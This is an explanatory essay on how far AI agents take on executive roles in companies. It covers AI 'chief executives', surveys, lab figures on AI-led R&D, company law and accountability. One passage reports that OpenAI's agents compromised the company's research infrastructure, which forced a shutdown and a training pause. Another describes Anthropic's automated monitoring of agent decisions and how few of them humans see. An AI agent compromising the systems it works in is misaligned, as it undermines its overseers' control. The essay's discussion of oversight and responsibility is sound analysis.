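A few companies have announced AI chief executives. The best known is Tang Yu, a virtual woman. The Chinese video game company NetDragon Websoft named her rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. NetDragon's announcement described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool that would speed up routine work and support decisions. Dictador, a Polish drinks company, gave the title to a humanoid robot called Mika, which helped find clients and choose artists to design bottles,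 while human executives kept the major decisions. The Business Times calls both appointments probable publicity stunts, which seems likely given how little language models could do in 2022.

The next such announcement would be easier to judge if readers knew how much the system can spend without a human signature, whom it has appointed or dismissed, and what happened the last time a human manager disagreed with it. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, has a corporate credit card and hired the shop's staff. That is more executive power than NetDragon claimed for Tang Yu in its announcement.

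Some large organisations have instead given AI a role on their boards. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed a non-voting AI observer in 2024. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state holding company, announced an AI board member with a vote in 2025. A single vote seldom decides the outcome. If eight human directors each have an independent 90% chance of supporting a proposal, they will split four against four, leaving the ninth vote to decide, only about once in 220 proposals. An AI member could have more influence through the analysis it gives the other directors before they vote.

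### What agents do in ordinary large companies

In May and June 2026 McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* notes that 36% of the sample worked for the larger organisations, so the 40% is a share of about 620 people.

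An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department, so the figure measures how widely agents have spread but not how much authority they have. According to Lider's *AI sve više ulazi u kompanije, ali još ne donosi očekivanu zaradu*, organisations use agents most in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Retailers and makers of consumer goods mainly use them in marketing and sales, while car, aircraft and chip makers use them to manage supply chains, stock and production. Chief executives delegate all of this work, usually to people several levels below them.

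AI has had less effect on profit than the spread of agents might suggest. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, and about 6% both attributed at least 5% of profit to it and called its impact significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions.

People are poor judges of their own productivity, and even a real gain may not show up in a company's accounts. If 100 analysts each save four hours a week, the company gains 400 hours a week, equal to ten full-time jobs. It earns more only if it sells what those hours produce or employs fewer people. Few companies seem to have cut jobs yet. The share of survey respondents who reported a decline in staff because of AI was about half the share who had expected one a year earlier. Rivals with the same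 tools can also lower their prices, which passes the gain on to customers.

Diario TI also describes a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, based on answers from almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Agents could do little for much of that period, so the survey is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

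Executives may also hear too little about problems with AI. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that middle managers and individual workers were more likely than executives to mention such problems. Another possible explanation is that executives use AI for easier tasks.

### The AI companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI probably use agents more than any ordinary company can. They have the newest models before anyone else, and much of their work is programming, which suits agents well. Both companies also sell agents, so they are likely to look for flattering figures.

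Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a regular measure of how much of its AI research and development AI performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work |
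|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general request, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution | None |

In February the share at AL4 was below 1%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) rightly puts "leads" in quotation marks, because a person still requests and supervises the work. Anthropic also had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. The models might overrate their own role, but a consistent bias would have raised the February figure too, so most of the increase is probably real.

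The choice of what to work on belongs to AL5, where Anthropic reports nothing. A high share at AL4 is little evidence of who makes this choice, because senior executives do such a small part of a company's work. A workforce of 42,000, about the size of Nvidia's, would work about 1.7 million hours in a 40-hour week. Ten top executives who each worked the 62.5 hours a week that Porter and Nohria found would account for 0.04% of that, so agents could lead 99.9% of the work at such a company without making any of its strategic decisions.

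OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something closer to strategy. It sorts the output of OpenAI's agents into six phases of research. The first, high-level planning, is deciding what to work on and where to put resources, and it made up a "minimal fraction" of the text the agents produced. That doesn't settle how much the agents decide, because a decision can fit in one sentence while the code that carries it out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI gives better evidence when it states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

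People at OpenAI had to make such a decision in July, when the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with new restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI had to weigh lost progress against the risk of further harm, which is the sort of decision a chief executive keeps, and it did not leave that to the agents that had caused the problem.

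Below that level, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because agents now solved them, although OpenAI's post mentions only one team that had stopped entirely.

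Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. If the earlier Russian-language account of OpenAI's figures is right that only 35% of such tasks succeed, then fewer than 18% succeed without help. OpenAI doesn't distinguish brief clarifications from interventions that saved a failing task, and human employees also ask their managers questions. But an agent at the top of a company would have no manager to ask except the board.

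### When decisions become the slowest step

An outside assessment suggests that agents can speed up a whole organisation. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup and adds that METR attributes most of it to AI.

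Others can't fully check the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment is still stronger evidence than a survey, and its evidence comes from a company where people remain in charge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

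Anthropic has also run into the reason why faster individual work may not make a company much faster. As Claude wrote more code, the people who reviewed the code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If programming takes 40% of a project and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.56 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. To double the overall speed, a company has to speed up at least half of the work.

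The same rule suggests why companies may want to move agents up the hierarchy. If executives' decisions take 5% of the time a company needs to develop a product, and agents make everything else 20 times as fast, the company will spend about half of its much shorter development time waiting for its executives. It could reduce that wait by letting agents make more of the decisions, so commercial pressure to delegate may grow even if agents are no better at making decisions than people are.

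### Software that manages people

The best-documented case of AI taking over a manager's decisions in a very large company comes from Amazon's warehouses. Dagens PS reports that Amazon tested a system that moved workers between tasks every three minutes, or up to 160 times in an eight-hour shift. Amazon hoped to save as many as 7 million working hours a year, equal to about 3,500 full-time jobs.

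During the test, several warehouse managers asked technicians on Slack to switch the system off because it ignored the strengths and weaknesses of individual workers. One manager complained that it couldn't tell a big, fast worker from an older, smaller colleague when it assigned tasks. Amazon replied that the comments came from a handful of managers early in the test and do not reflect how the system works today. Both accounts could be true if Amazon has since improved the system in response to the objections. The system may not be an agent built on a language model, and people chose what it should optimise.

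Other projects involve more senior roles but have produced fewer results. Mark Zuckerberg is training an agent to help with his work as chief executive of Meta, and a virtual copy of himself so that he can be present throughout the company at once. Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, has described a central "intelligence layer" to which everyone in the company would report. According to Dagens PS, neither plan gives the AI the final say.

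Dorsey's plan could still move a lot of influence from people to software. Mintzberg counted collecting and passing on information among a chief executive's main roles. If 10,000 employees report to an AI that picks the five problems the chief executive hears about each morning, the AI partly determines the company's priorities without holding any office. A human chief of staff has the same kind of influence, but the chief executive can also talk to the people whose reports the chief of staff left out.

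Huang expected people to stay at the top of the hierarchy. In March 2026 he told reporters that in ten years Nvidia might have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents (Angelo, 2026, *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future*). Each employee would direct 100 agents on average, so even junior staff would become managers. But the number of agents is a poor measure of their importance, because a company can start another thousand copies whenever it likes.

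### What company law allows

Many of the largest American companies, including Nvidia, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires every director to be human. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. The others may be companies, but software can't take those seats either, because it is not a legal person and so can't own property, enter into a contract or owe anyone a duty. As of 2025, no jurisdiction recognised AI as a legal person, according to BCG, a consultancy.

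A chief executive is an officer and need not be a director. Delaware's statute lets the company set officers' titles and duties, and doesn't explicitly require officers to be human. But Delaware's courts hold that officers owe the company the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. US federal law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A listed company with an AI chief executive would therefore need a human to sign the certification.

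An agent could still do most of the work. Delaware law requires the board to manage the business or direct others who manage it. A board could appoint a human chief executive and let her use an agent to set prices, choose suppliers and move up to $50 million a year between divisions. The board has to approve some decisions itself, such as a merger, but an agent could choose the target and draft the agreement.

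The directors would have to understand what they were approving. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent in agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not seen the agreement. Directors who approved an agent's merger plan as quickly could expect similar criticism. Delaware law does protect directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but the statute was written with human advisers in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers an agent's advice.

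British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. They may delegate tasks but must still supervise them. An English court explained this after the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995 with losses of more than £800 million. It disqualified three of the bank's senior managers from serving as company directors because they had failed to supervise properly. Leeson had hidden his losses, but the managers had not asked enough questions about profits that looked too good.

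A company may be able to avoid the need for a human in charge. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that someone could set up an American limited liability company, require it in the operating agreement to act on a program's output, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. It would also be odd for a large listed company, whose shareholders expect to elect a board.

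Because the law bars AI agents from being directors, their absence from boards is not evidence that they lack the ability. British law also forbids anyone under 16 to be a director, however good they are at business. A human name on the annual report also doesn't prove that a human made the decisions.

### The case for a company without people

BCG describes a hypothetical insurer with no employees that settles claims within minutes and charges half as much as its rivals. Its agents work around the clock, the company can copy them when demand rises, and they need no salaries or offices. BCG expects such companies to appear first in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical.

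The halved price is probably too optimistic. If an insurer pays out $65 in claims for every $100 it collects, eliminating every other cost would lower the price by only 35%. To cut the price further, it would have to pay fewer claims or choose safer customers. The basic argument still holds, because an insurer that cut its price by 20% or 30% could take a lot of business from older insurers.

BCG also expects agents to carry out a chief executive's decisions immediately and without resistance, and suggests that such a company could set its strategy every week. That would help when a decision was right, but agents would carry out a wrong one just as quickly, with nobody in the position of Amazon's warehouse managers to object. A company that reconsidered its strategy every week might also have given up on CUDA long before it paid off.

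Even BCG expects human founders to set the mission and take on the legal duties. Skyfall AI hopes to automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps next year, according to HotNews.ro's *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere*. But its technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, told Dagens PS that people should always bear some responsibility.

### Why a person should answer, and when it helps

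Customers don't always need a human executive to get their money back. In 2024, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger about a refund, but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay. Companies already have to pay for harm their employees and machines cause, and the same principle can cover agents.

A responsible person matters more when the company can't pay. If an agent runs a company with $1 million in assets and causes $50 million in damage, the victims will recover at most 2% of their losses from the company. A human director probably couldn't pay the other $49 million either, but compulsory insurance could, and the insurer would have a reason to check the agent before covering the company.

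The threat of damages has a limited effect on directors because insurance or the company usually pays. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) that outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets in only 13 cases in 25 years. Dismissal, disgrace and prison are harder to insure against, but they deter only people, not AI agents. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for decisions that could involve fraud or serious injury.

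But that person must be able to control the agents. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence. This could easily happen in a company with as many agents as Anthropic, where about 30,000 work at any one time on the most-used internal platform. In August, Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most serious. The employees who assign the agents' work see more of it, but no executive could follow it all.

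Good records would make it easier to find out who or what was at fault after a mistake. Skyfall AI says its software stores each decision with the owner's rule that permitted it, and can include a forecast of the result. A board could use such records to find out whether the agent had broken a rule or the rule was bad. They would be less useful for preventing mistakes, because a person would need time to read them before the agent acted.

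If a director needs an hour to understand each major decision and the agents propose 100 a week, she would need 100 hours a week to understand them all. Otherwise she would sign some decisions without understanding them. The company could make fewer major decisions or appoint more directors, but either would give up some of the speed that made the agents attractive.
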